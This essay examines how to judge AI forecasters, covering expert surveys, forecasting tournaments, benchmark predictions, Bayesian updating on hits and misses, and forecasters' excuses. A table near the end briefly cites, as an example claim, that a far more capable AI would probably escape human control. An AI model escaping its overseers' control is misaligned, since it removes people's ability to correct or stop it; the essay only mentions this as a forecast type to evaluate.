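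The errors had a pattern, though. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, points out that language and programming advanced faster than the researchers had expected, while games and robotics advanced more slowly. The two kinds of error roughly cancelled out.

Alexander's 2023 check also came too early to catch some of the largest errors. The researchers surveyed in 2016 had predicted that AI would prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals by 2066, and in 2023 that forecast still looked safe. It turned out to be wrong by about forty years when Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in 2026.

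Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same questions and mostly different people. This time nine milestones came earlier than the median forecast and none came later. Eight of the nine fell outside the researchers' 90% range. Some had already happened when the survey went out. For example, an AI program beat professional poker players in 2019, but the researchers expected that milestone in 2027.

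The researchers surveyed may have assumed that a survey wouldn't ask about something that had already happened. But that doesn't explain their errors on five other milestones, which they expected to take between four and ten years and which ChatGPT achieved about three months after the survey closed. They also predicted the order of the milestones poorly. The correlation between the expected and actual order was only about 0.1 to 0.2.

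Alexander suspects that many researchers were choosing a number of years that sounded right, such as six for something hard but not impossible. Someone who always says "six years" will look brilliant if the event comes in six years and foolish if it comes next month. He tested this by comparing the two surveys, which were six years apart. If the researchers had been forecasting specific dates, those dates should have stayed the same unless there was news. If they had been repeating the same number of years, the dates should have moved six years later. The median milestone moved three years later, halfway between these two results.

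If he is right, the researchers in 2016 and 2022 used much the same method, and the 2016 group was lucky. Someone judging only by results would have trusted the researchers most just before their worst performance.

### What inconsistent answers reveal

Surveys seldom record reasons, but a judge can still check whether the answers are consistent. In 2016 Grace asked about human-level performance in two ways. One question used the definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and the median answer was 2061. The other followed a list of jobs and asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and the median answer was 2138.

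An occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every occupation too. The date forecast for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 77 years later. That gap is almost six times as large as the shift in the forecast after a year that included ChatGPT.

Smaller questions had the same problem. When Grace asked for the year by which AI would have an even chance of classifying images in a certain way, the answer was 2020, but when she asked for the chance that it would do so by 2026, the answer was also 50%.

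Alexander's explanation is that most of these researchers had never thought about the question before. They built vision programs or robot arms and made up an answer on the spot. This seems likely, and it means the survey date is closer to a first impression than to the result of an analysis. It doesn't show whether the date is too early or too late. Some researchers may have had careful models, but we can't pick them out from the median.

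Experienced forecasters can be inconsistent too. After the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the organisers sent the participants a further survey. It asked for the chance of "transformative AI" by 2070, which it defined as the world economy growing by more than 15% in a year. It also asked for the chance of growth above 15% by 2100, without the label. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up these answers with the organisers, gives the following figures:

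| Group | "Transformative AI" by 2070 | Growth above 15% by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.8% | 3% |
| All experts | 16% | 10% |
| AI experts | 15% | 5% |

By these definitions, both columns describe the same event, but the first gives its probability by 2070 and the second by 2100. If everyone had been consistent, every group's figure would have been at least as high in the second column. At least one was lower, so some people must have contradicted themselves. Perhaps the words "transformative AI" made people think about recent progress in AI, while the plain question made them think about the history of economic growth.

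Unlike the tournament itself, this survey offered no reward for accuracy, and people may have rushed it. But the machine-learning researchers weren't offered one either.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament brought together 80 superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and other risks. They worked in teams for four months and stopped updating their forecasts on October 31, 2022. The organisers at the Forecasting Research Institute rewarded them for accuracy and for writing explanations that helped others forecast better.

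Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report on a forecasting tournament meant partly to test whether people with opposing views could persuade each other. The experts were more worried than the superforecasters about long-term threats, above all AI, and neither group changed the other's views much.

The participants made forecasts on 172 questions, and the outcomes of 38 were known by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the results. Four of the questions were about what AI systems would achieve. Three of these concerned benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, and the fourth the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

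| What happened | Chance given by superforecasters | Chance given by AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (problems from high school contests) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

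Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. The four mistakes are related, because all four results depended on language models improving quickly. Anyone who didn't foresee that was likely to do badly on every row.

The forecasters made the opposite mistake about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

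The superforecasters expected less change, which made them less wrong on both climate questions but more wrong about AI. This may help explain why the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Overall scores are therefore weak evidence of who was better on AI.

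Members of the public did far worse, but two simple rules, assuming no change and continuing the current trend, did at least as well as the individual forecasters. The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend rule.

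Trend extrapolation still needs a trend to extend, and on the Olympiad question there was hardly any. People also have to choose which trend to use. Hadshar quotes a team that disagreed about when advanced AI would arrive. Some members extended the progress of the last year or two. Others pointed out that AI had been around for about 75 years, "with many optimistic predictions" that had failed to allow for the difficulties. Both groups took an outside view, but they used different reference classes, and the failed forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s were still affecting forecasts in 2022.

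The explanations also show that people were copying from one another. One team cited Cotra's revised date, the Metaculus forecasting site and the survey of machine-learning researchers, and suggested deferring to those who had thought about the subject longest. Deferring was sensible for each forecaster, but anyone who later counts the tournament, Metaculus and the survey as three separate pieces of evidence will count some opinions more than once.

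More results are due in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level AI, exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%, although only five AI experts answered. So far, the institute has found no consistent link between people's short-run accuracy and their views on long-term risk, with correlations close to zero.

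### Was 2.3% a reasonable forecast?

The Olympiad result was the tournament's biggest surprise about AI. Olympiad contestants write proofs for six problems over two days. In July 2025, models from Google and OpenAI each solved the first five problems and scored 35 points out of 42. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, this was exactly the score needed for a gold medal.

To judge the 2.3% fairly, we need to compare it with other public forecasts of the same achievement that existed by October 2022. Early that year, the AI researcher Paul Christiano published *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, about a disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. A commenter on the post said 30% but could offer only an intuition. A play-money market had also opened on the question, and one trader reported pushing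 its probability down from 58% to 40%.

A superforecaster who looked into the question could have found several reasons to expect a gold medal:

- A contestant can sometimes win gold by solving only four of the six problems, and there would be several contests in which to try.
- Some types of problem suit machines. A former silver medallist who had helped to choose problems for a similar contest thought that a program could already solve most of the geometry. He also gave better than even odds that AI would solve the easiest combinatorics problems by 2024.
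- AI had just improved enormously on easier contest problems. The best score on MATH was about 7% in January 2021. Superforecasters in a contest run by the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt then predicted about 13% by June 2022, and thought that more than 20% was extremely unlikely. The actual score was 50%.
- In the 2022 survey, machine-learning researchers expected AI to match the best competitors in the Putnam, a hard contest for university students, by 2027. In 2016 they had said 2051.

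There were also good reasons for doubt. Most college-educated adults would get well under half of the MATH problems right, and Olympiad problems are much harder and require complete proofs. Christiano noted that few people had invested in programs that prove theorems, and that there was almost no trend to extrapolate. He settled on his low figure of 8% only after looking up past problems and medal thresholds.

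One way to see how confident 2.3% was is to spread it over the contests that remained. The 2022 Olympiad was over, which left those of 2023, 2024 and 2025. If the chance of a gold medal was the same each year, call it $p$, then:

$$1 - (1 - p)^3 = 0.023$$

This makes $p$ about 0.8%. The AI experts' 8.6% works out at about 3% a year. A forecaster who had just seen the best score on MATH reach almost four times the prediction had little basis for being more than 99% sure about each of the next three contests. (The chance would really have risen from year to year, but that doesn't change the total.)

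The strongest defence of the lower figure rests on the wording. Yudkowsky complained that the rules of an existing challenge required developers to release their AI publicly before the contest, so a capable system might not count. A forecaster who thought an AI had to "win" a medal officially could reasonably have gone lower than Christiano, but hardly to less than a third of his figure.

Under the diligence standard, the 2.3% forecast deserves a poor mark and the 8.6% forecast a fair one. The evidence available in 2022 supported a forecast between about 5% and 20%. The MATH result matters most here because it exposed a mistake that forecasters could have corrected. Planned Obsolescence reports that Steinhardt had been even less optimistic than his superforecasters in 2021. In mid-2022 he made new predictions for the following July, and the results fell near the middle of his ranges, at the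 41st percentile for MATH and the 66th for MMLU.

Still, the gold medal was not obvious in 2022. The models had no points to spare, and neither solved the sixth problem, which is usually the hardest and which Christiano had given AI only a 4% chance of solving. According to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*, OpenAI's result came from a team of three who took up the challenge only a few months before the contest and saw it as a long bet even in 2025.

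### Metaculus and the things that are hard to count

Starting in 2019, Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast thousands of questions, ran a tournament on AI progress for Open Philanthropy. The tournament offered prize money and had 111 questions, with deadlines from six months to more than six years away. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023.

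Taken together, the forecasts had no bias towards fast or slow progress, because errors in opposite directions again cancelled out. The forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures such as the value of technology companies, though by too little to rule out chance.

Prieto mentions one possible reading of the results, that AI was getting better at tests faster than it was affecting the world, but doubts some of the measures. The questions on computing power were partly about the world's top supercomputers, most of which scientists use for simulations, not AI. The number of papers in a six-month period may depend on when conference deadlines fall. And most of the questions closed before ChatGPT had much time to affect anything.

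The forecasts were only a little better than chance. On Metaculus's scale, a forecaster who spreads the probability evenly over all the possible answers scores zero. These forecasts averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all questions of this kind on the site. Forecasts were no worse with longer deadlines or fewer forecasters. Alexander cites a separate analysis of yes-or-no questions, which also found that the site did better than a simple formula on AI, but by less than on other subjects. AI may be harder to forecast, or Metaculus may have chosen harder questions about it.

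### The AI Digest survey, where some reasons survive

A survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI to the public, is more useful for judging reasoning, because some people wrote down why they had chosen their numbers. It asked 421 people to forecast AI progress to the end of 2025. They were not typical. Most had come through the site's newsletter or its posts on X, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI helped to analyse the results, starting with five benchmarks:

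| Benchmark | What it tests | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research problems (1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

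Two of the medians were almost exactly right. Epoch AI also calls the OSWorld median fairly close, but it originally reported the result as 66.3% and has since corrected it to 72.6%. These forecasts were still much better than those of 2021 and 2022, although they were made only about a year ahead.

The written reasons show that the good medians included some careless forecasts. Each RE-Bench problem has a highest possible score, which respondents could work out from information in the survey. These maximums average 1.82, but some respondents forecast more than that. Others called their own forecast a naive guess.

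On SWE-bench Verified, the forecasters' reasoning was better than their predictions. Some argued that AI companies were training their models to do well on this test, and that scores tend to rise quickly once they start to climb. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were right and doesn't fully understand why scores stopped at about 81%. It advises the forecasters not to change their views much in response to the miss. By contrast, some forecasters whose Cybench predictions were too low had ignored the existing trend and said only that the test was hard. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that might alarm people.

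A question about biological and other weapons is the clearest example of why forecasters' reasons matter. OpenAI rated the risk from its models in this area as medium, and the median forecaster gave a 30% chance that the rating would rise to high, which it did. Epoch AI counts this as an underestimate, though a 30% forecast that comes true isn't much evidence of a mistake alone. The forecasters' explanations are better evidence. OpenAI defined high risk as a model being able either to help an expert develop a new kind of threat or to give meaningful help to someone with only basic training. Many forecasters correctly argued that the first would be difficult, but they underestimated how much models could help beginners.

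The largest miss was on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI by the end of 2025. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Annualised revenue is current revenue scaled up to a full year, and some forecasters might have confused it with total revenue for 2025. But of the 33 who explained their forecasts, nine clearly used the right measure, only two clearly used the wrong one, and the other 22 were too vague to tell.

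A better explanation is that the survey gave them an old starting figure. It put the companies' revenue at $4.7 billion, using a number for OpenAI from August 2024. By the end of that year the true figure was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure:

$$\frac{16}{4.7} \approx 3.4 \qquad\qquad 6.4 \times 3.4 \approx 22$$

With an up-to-date figure and the same growth, the forecast would have been about $22 billion. The rest of the gap came from underestimated growth, since revenue rose about 4.8-fold. When the error is measured in growth rates, the old figure accounts for roughly half of it. The forecasters deserve little blame for that half, because the organisers gave them the number and the December figures weren't yet easy to find. They are responsible for the growth rate, but many had reasonably extended a trend of two- to threefold growth a year.

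The forecasters were unusually optimistic about AI but still underestimated how much customers would pay for it, which also complicates the idea that AI does better on tests than in the real world. They did overestimate public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

People who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but neither group was significantly more accurate. As Epoch AI explains, someone can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still think HLMI is decades away, because they doubt that benchmarks measure what matters.

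### A panel that collects reasons

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a monthly survey that records much more of people's reasoning. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a group of 339 experts. In the first surveys, they and other participants wrote 1.7 million words of explanation. About half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts, which a single median would hide.

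In spring 2026 the panel forecast when AGI would arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. It would be easy to read this as an even chance of AGI by about 2050, but the question had two parts. The experts first gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, at some time before 2100, that AGI exists. They then gave a date on the assumption that this would happen. Multiplying the two gives a rough overall chance by 2050:

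$$0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$$

That is 40%. The experts' answers imply an even chance only in the late 2050s.

Participants in the same survey also forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time it takes a human expert. The best result when the survey opened on April 20 was 1.5 hours. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, the evaluator METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the increase forecast over eight months came in under three weeks.

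Participants who had also answered in 2025 now expected AI to have a larger effect on society by 2040 than they had before. Superforecasters changed their forecasts about twice as much as experts did, which brought the two groups closer together. Most individuals changed their answers only slightly.

Even this panel has had trouble with wording. One question described slow, moderate and rapid progress and asked what share of the panel would choose each description at the end of 2030. An expert who is sure progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, should answer 25% for rapid. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) show that the institute changed its report after critics pointed out that such answers aren't probabilities.

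The panel's forecasts about the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize, depend even more on the exact wording of the question. The question was whether AI would solve one of the problems or substantially help to solve it. The median expert gave about a 20% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2040. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, who also works on the panel, explains how he reached his own figures of 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040.

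Mayland read the rules of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes. A solution counts only if at least two years have passed since its publication and mathematicians generally accept it. For a solution to count by the end of 2027, somebody would have had to publish it by the end of 2025, so he put the chance for that date close to zero. For the later dates, the biggest influence on him was a remark in early 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland had to decide whether Hassabis was serious or exaggerating.

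The Riemann hypothesis is one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Alpöge released the proof he found with Claude in November 2026, so the prize's two-year waiting period cannot end before late 2028, and the question about 2027 will resolve as "no". Mayland's 2% will earn an almost perfect Brier score, and he deserves it because he worked out what the question was asking. But anyone who took his 2% as the chance of AI producing such a proof by 2027 would have been badly misled.

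Seventeen forecasters on Metaculus answered a stricter version, in which the AI has to work independently. Their median answer to *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) is December 2035. Alpöge guided Claude for part of the way, so his proof doesn't settle that question.

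## How far an outcome should change the verdict

The forecasters who expected too high a score on SWE-bench Verified had argued well, and Epoch AI sensibly advised them not to change their views much after the miss. But the advice doesn't specify how much they should have changed them. If misses never counted, a judge could keep trusting someone who wrote thoughtful explanations but was wrong every time. Judging by outcomes alone would again mean preferring a lucky guesser to the Dartmouth group.

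### Why results deserve some weight

A grader can judge only the reasoning that a forecaster wrote down. In the largest study of tournament forecasts, the median explanation was 35 words long. That is too short to show what the forecaster had read, what they had ignored and how much they relied on instinct, all of which affect whether a forecast comes true. Baron and Hershey, whose experiments showed people giving outcomes too much weight, agree that outcomes often deserve some weight. They think judging a decision by its outcome can be appropriate when the decision maker knew a lot that the judge does not and the judge has little else to go on, especially if decision makers have a motive to deceive the people evaluating them.

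American courts have argued over the same point. *Hindsight Evidence* (Wittlin, 2016) describes a case in which a police officer shot a driver who had reached into his coat. The officer said the driver moved quickly, as if going for a weapon, but other witnesses disputed this. The driver was unarmed. Most of the appeal judges held that the jury should not hear this, because the officer could not have known it when he fired. The dissenters thought it would help the jury decide how the driver had moved and whether to believe the officer. Wittlin wants courts to admit such evidence more often than they do.

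The dissenters' argument applies to forecasters who hint at private knowledge. Demis Hassabis remarked that Google DeepMind might soon solve a Millennium Prize Problem, but outsiders could not inspect the research behind his remark. What the company then achieved is some evidence of what he had seen. An outcome would be much weaker evidence about a forecaster who had published all their data.

Good writing can also mislead a judge. In a Good Judgment Project experiment, people scored on how well they followed the project's forecasting guidelines were more persuasive but less accurate than people scored on results (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017, *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*). Yet in every group, people who said they were using the guidelines tended to be more accurate. Chang and colleagues admit that they tried only one version of each scoring scheme,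 and that better guidelines might have closed the gap.

Complexity may be part of the explanation. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three experiments in which making people answer for their method rather than their results improved their judgment on fairly simple tasks. The advantage did not extend to tasks in which people had to consider several clues in combination, and forecasting AI is closer to these more complex tasks.

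The last argument for judging by results is that they are hard to fake. Tetlock and Mellers describe the worry that rules about method become "Potemkin-village facades", which organisations put up to deflect awkward questions. Reviewers may pass poor work because they share the author's outlook or fear the boss. Judging by results also protects dissenters, because colleagues can easily call their methods deficient. AI researchers could dismiss Dreyfus as an outsider, but the number theory theorems that Herbert Gelernter had expected by 1963 still did not appear.

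But people do manipulate results. Tetlock and Mellers give the example of managers at the food company H. J. Heinz, who received bonuses only if earnings rose from one year to the next. They changed the timing of shipments and paid in advance for services, which produced steady growth on paper but cost the company money. A forecaster can do something similar by choosing easy questions. Someone who predicts no rain in Phoenix, Arizona, every day of the summer will nearly always be right. Results are therefore most useful when someone other than the forecaster has chosen the questions, deadlines and scoring rule.

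### When a result is evidence

Baron and Hershey use a deck of cards to explain the limit on what people can learn from an outcome. People who don't know how many of the cards are red learn something about the deck from each card they draw, but they learn nothing about it if they already know it's an ordinary deck and they put each card back and reshuffle. A forecast is usually more like the unknown deck, because the judge can't be sure what the right probability was or how the forecaster arrived at theirs.

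In *Judgment by outcomes*, Hershey and Baron (1992) returned to the question of when judging by outcomes is justified. They criticised research on the subject for not showing that the practice is a bias. This fits their earlier point that a failure can be fair evidence about what the decision maker knew.

In a reply with the same main title, *Judgment by Outcomes*, Lipshitz (1995) objected that their criticism relied on a "probabilistic version of affirming the consequent". Affirming the consequent is the mistake of arguing that because rain makes the street wet and the street is wet, it must have rained. Lipshitz also argued that researchers can study how people judge by outcomes without first deciding whether doing so is a bias.

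If bad decisions turn out badly more often than good ones, a bad result makes it more likely than before that the decision was bad. But even if bad decisions usually turn out badly, a bad result doesn't show that the decision was probably bad, because good decisions might turn out badly almost as often, or might be much more common. Lipshitz's objection therefore applies to a judge who concludes from a miss alone that the reasoning was probably unsound, but not to one who only becomes more doubtful.

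### Working out the size of the change

We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how far an outcome should change our verdict on a decision. Wittlin explains it with 200 imaginary decisions, half of them good and half bad. Of these, 25 of the good decisions and 75 of the bad ones turn out badly. Before learning the result, we would give any one decision a 50% chance of being bad. If we learn that it turned out badly, the chance rises to 75%, because 75 of the 100 decisions that turned out badly were bad ones.

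The rule gives the same answer without the counting. We start with the odds before the result, and multiply them by how many times more likely the result is under one explanation than under the other:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{chance of this result if sound}}{\text{chance of this result if unsound}}$$

Suppose a forecaster gives each of several claims an 80% chance of coming true. If the forecaster is sound, 80% of them do, compared with only 40% if the forecaster is unsound. Before seeing any results, we put the odds that the forecaster is sound at 1 to 1.

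The first claim fails. A sound forecaster would miss 20% of the time and an unsound one 60% of the time, so the odds that the forecaster is sound fall from even to 1 to 3, or a 25% chance. If the claim had come true, the odds would have doubled to 2 to 1, or a 67% chance. One miss is therefore a good reason to trust the forecaster less, but they may still have been sound but unlucky.

With ten independent claims, each hit doubles the odds and each miss divides them by three. Seven hits and three misses give:

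$$2^7 \times \left(\frac{1}{3}\right)^3 = \frac{128}{27} \approx 4.7$$

Odds of 4.7 to 1 are a chance of about 83%. A slightly different record can change the answer a lot:

| Hits out of ten | Chance that the forecaster is sound |
|---|---|
| 8 | 97% |
| 7 | 83% |
| 6 | 44% |
| 5 | 12% |

The answer also depends on how bad we think unsound forecasters are. If we assume that 60% of their claims come true, rather than 40%, a forecaster who gets seven of ten right has a 48% chance of being sound, almost the same as before we saw the results. Ten results can be enough to identify a badly overconfident forecaster, but not a moderately overconfident one.

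A judge who has already graded the reasoning need not start from even odds. For example, a careful argument might earn odds of 4 to 1 that the forecaster is sound, and a careless one odds of 1 to 4. If the careful forecaster then misses and the careless one gets a hit, the careful forecaster's probability of being sound falls from 80% to 57%, and the careless one's rises from 20% to 33%. The judge should still prefer the person who reasoned better. If the same thing happens again, the probabilities become 31% and 50%, and the order reverses. These starting odds are invented, and a judge with more faith in the grades would need more results to change the order.

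### Several misses with one cause

The calculation for ten claims assumed that they were independent. Forecasts about AI often aren't, because many of them depend on the same belief about how fast the field is moving. If a forecaster makes four claims at 80% and all four fail independently, the chance that the forecaster is sound drops from 50% to about 1%. If all four claims instead rely on one assumption and are bound to fail together when it fails, the first miss lowers the chance to 25%. The other three misses don't change it, because they would follow whether or not the forecaster was sound.

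Real forecasts fall somewhere between fully independent and fully dependent on one another. Suppose a sound forecaster who had missed once would miss each of the others 90% of the time, and an unsound one 95% of the time. If every forecast misses, the chance that the forecaster was sound falls only to 22%. Likewise, someone who guessed correctly that language models would improve quickly, and made seven forecasts based on that guess, deserves little more credit than for one correct forecast.

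This matters for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where the AI experts gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters to all four results about AI systems. For the gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%, so the experts' figure was 3.7 times as high. The ratios for the three benchmarks were 2.3, 3.5 and 2.2. If the four results were independent, we could multiply the ratios together:

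$$2.3 \times 3.5 \times 2.2 \times 3.7 \approx 65$$

A judge who began with even odds on which group understood AI progress better would then be 98% sure it was the experts. But suppose any AI able to win the gold medal was certain to reach the three benchmark scores too. The chance of all four results would then equal the chance of the gold medal alone, and the odds would be only 3.7 to 1 in the experts' favour, or 79%. The second figure is probably closer to the truth, since all four results depended on the same rapid improvement in language models.

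### Warnings that do not come true

A result is even less informative when the forecaster gave the event a low probability. Imagine a sound forecaster whose 10% warnings come true 10% of the time, and an unsound one whose 10% warnings come true only 3% of the time. The unsound forecaster exaggerates the danger more than threefold. One of them issues a warning and nothing happens. The sound forecaster would see this result 90% of the time and the unsound one 97% of the time:

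$$\frac{0.90}{0.97} \approx 0.93$$

If we start out 50% confident that a forecaster is sound, one 10% warning about an event that doesn't happen lowers our confidence to about 48%. Lowering it to 25% would take about fifteen such warnings, all independent, or a single failed 80% claim. People who mock a 10% warning because the event didn't happen are treating it as a prediction that the event would happen.

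If the event does happen, the effect is much larger, and the chance that the forecast was sound rises from 50% to 77%. Most of the evidence about someone who gives low-probability warnings therefore comes from the rare occasions when one comes true, and a judge may wait decades for the first. Until then, the judge has to rely on the forecaster's reasoning, or on the same person's other claims that will be settled sooner. Careless forecasters can also go undetected, because outcomes will rarely discredit a string of 10% warnings.

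### Can this method excuse anything?

The main objection to process-based evaluation is that a clever forecaster can always find a reason why a miss should not count. Tetlock met many such reasons when he questioned experts for his 2005 book. By the end, according to *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, people who had started out confident in their own forecasts sounded like radical sceptics about forecasting of any kind. Tetlock and Mellers discuss most of the following defences, and each of them is sometimes fair:

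| Defence | A case where it has some merit | A test |
|---|---|---|
| "Only the timing was off" | In 1988, someone expected the Soviet Union to break up within ten years but not within five. It broke up in 1991, and most experts were further from the truth | Compare the size of the error with other people's errors at the time |
| "I was almost right" | A candidate lost by a few hundred votes | Ask whether the forecaster would accept this from a rival |
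| "Nobody could have foreseen that shock" | The weather did something that no meteorologist of the day could have explained | Check whether careful people had already described the problem |
| "People acted on my warning" | Programmers repaired many computers before 2000, which may be why so few failed when the date changed | Look at places where nobody acted |
| "I made the right mistake" | Overlooking a secret weapons programme would be worse than raising a false alarm | Ask for the probability separately from the cost of each error |

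The timing defence doesn't help Herbert Simon much. He predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years, and it took forty. Someone who uses this defence can name a new date and let people hold them to it, although the wait may be long. According to *Long range subjective probability*, a draft of the study by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, some of the questions Tetlock put to experts in 1988 and 1997 could not be fully settled until 2022.

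On the defence about shocks, Wittlin discusses a weather forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain on a day that stays dry. If we know that the science of the time couldn't have predicted the weather that day, a good forecaster was as likely to miss as a bad one, so the miss doesn't change our opinion of this one. If we don't know why it stayed dry, the miss may count against the forecaster. A forecaster who uses this defence therefore has to show that nobody could have foreseen the problem. The Dartmouth organisers could show this about the difficulty of parsing English, but Minsky could not have shown it in 1967, when the report on machine translation and Dreyfus's paper were already in print.

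The defence "I made the right mistake" confuses estimating a probability with deciding whether to act on it. Tetlock and Mellers imagine three analysts who are equally good at telling which countries are building nuclear weapons. One raises the alarm on slight evidence, one waits for strong evidence and the third is in between. They make different mistakes, and the one with the most false alarms may be just as skilled as the others. The defence is therefore fair for a decision to raise the alarm but poor for a probability, because a forecaster who thinks a danger is 5% likely can say so and still argue that 5% is high enough to act on. Even when Tetlock adjusted his scoring to allow for this defence, the hedgehogs, who applied one big idea to everything, still scored worse than the other experts.

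The experts often said that their own forecasts had been near misses and should not be held against them, but almost none said the same for other people who had predicted something that did not happen. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, find a similar double standard in political debates, where partisans tend to want people they distrust judged strictly by results and people they trust given allowances for uncertainty. A reader who forgives the optimists of the 1960s because they reasoned well, but dismisses Dreyfus because computers eventually learned language, should check that they are applying the same standard to both.

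### Rules that limit excuses

The best protection is to fix the grade before anyone knows the result. This is easy for new forecasts, because a judge can grade the written reasons on the day they appear, turn the grade into starting odds, and record how far a hit or a miss would move them. An excellent forecaster might start at 9 to 1, which is a 90% chance of being sound. With the figures used above for claims at 80%, one miss lowers this to 75%, a second independent miss to 50% and a third to 25%. Good reasoning therefore justifies only limited patience with misses. The judge must never start at 100%, because Bayes' rule would then keep the verdict at 100% no matter how many misses followed.

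It is too late to do this for the famous old predictions, but a judge can still write down the standard before applying it.

The second rule is to accept only reasons that the forecaster gave, or that existed, at the time. I. J. Good can cite the wide ranges around his dates because he published them with the dates. Simon could not defend his chess forecast by explaining years later that he had meant only the direction of progress. If a forecast depended on a condition, such as steady funding, the forecaster should have said so. A judge can allow for an unstated condition if everybody took it for granted then, but should make the same allowance for other forecasts from the period.

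Finally, repeated misses in the same direction should count against the method if the forecaster had a chance to learn between them. Without that chance, misses with a shared cause count as little more than one. In Jacob Steinhardt's 2021 contest, superforecasters badly underestimated the score that AI would reach on the MATH benchmark by June 2022. When the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament closed that October, superforecasters again gave too little chance to rapid progress on the same benchmark. The four AI misses in that tournament may amount to little more than one, but they are separate from the miss in Steinhardt's contest, because the later forecasters could have known about it.

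The two contests may have had different forecasters, so the second miss counts mainly against the habit of expecting slow progress on benchmarks. Steinhardt also underestimated progress in 2021, but his next forecasts were much better, so his first miss should count less against his later forecasts.

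## Deciding how much to trust today's AI risk forecasters

Steinhardt's improvement is a good reason to trust his next forecast about a benchmark, but a much weaker reason to trust him on whether very capable AI would be dangerous, because he would have to work that out from different evidence. People who warn about AI usually make both sorts of claim, as do people who think the warnings are overblown, and readers tend to accept or reject both together.

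### Splitting up the claims

To avoid this, a reader can sort a forecaster's claims into four kinds:

| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI will be able to do all the work of a software engineer | Benchmarks, trials in real companies |
| Timing | It will do so by 2029 | Trends, and the forecaster's earlier dates |
| Harm if built | An AI far more capable than people would probably escape their control | Arguments about what goals training produces, experiments on existing systems |
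| Policy | Governments should limit the largest training runs | All of the above, plus the costs of acting and of waiting |

The reader then takes these steps:

1. Write down each claim in the forecaster's own words, with its date and any probability.
2. Grade the recorded reasons for each claim separately, and leave the grade blank if the forecaster gave none.
3. Add outcomes where they exist, remembering that one hit or miss should usually change a grade only modestly.
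4. Carry trust from one claim to another only if the forecaster used the same reasoning for both.
5. Compare the forecaster with others who made the same kind of claim.

The fourth step makes the most difference. Someone who foresaw higher benchmark scores by extending a trend in computing power deserves some trust when they extend that trend for two more years. But the trend has no bearing on what an AI would try to do, so their success is no reason to trust their predictions about that.

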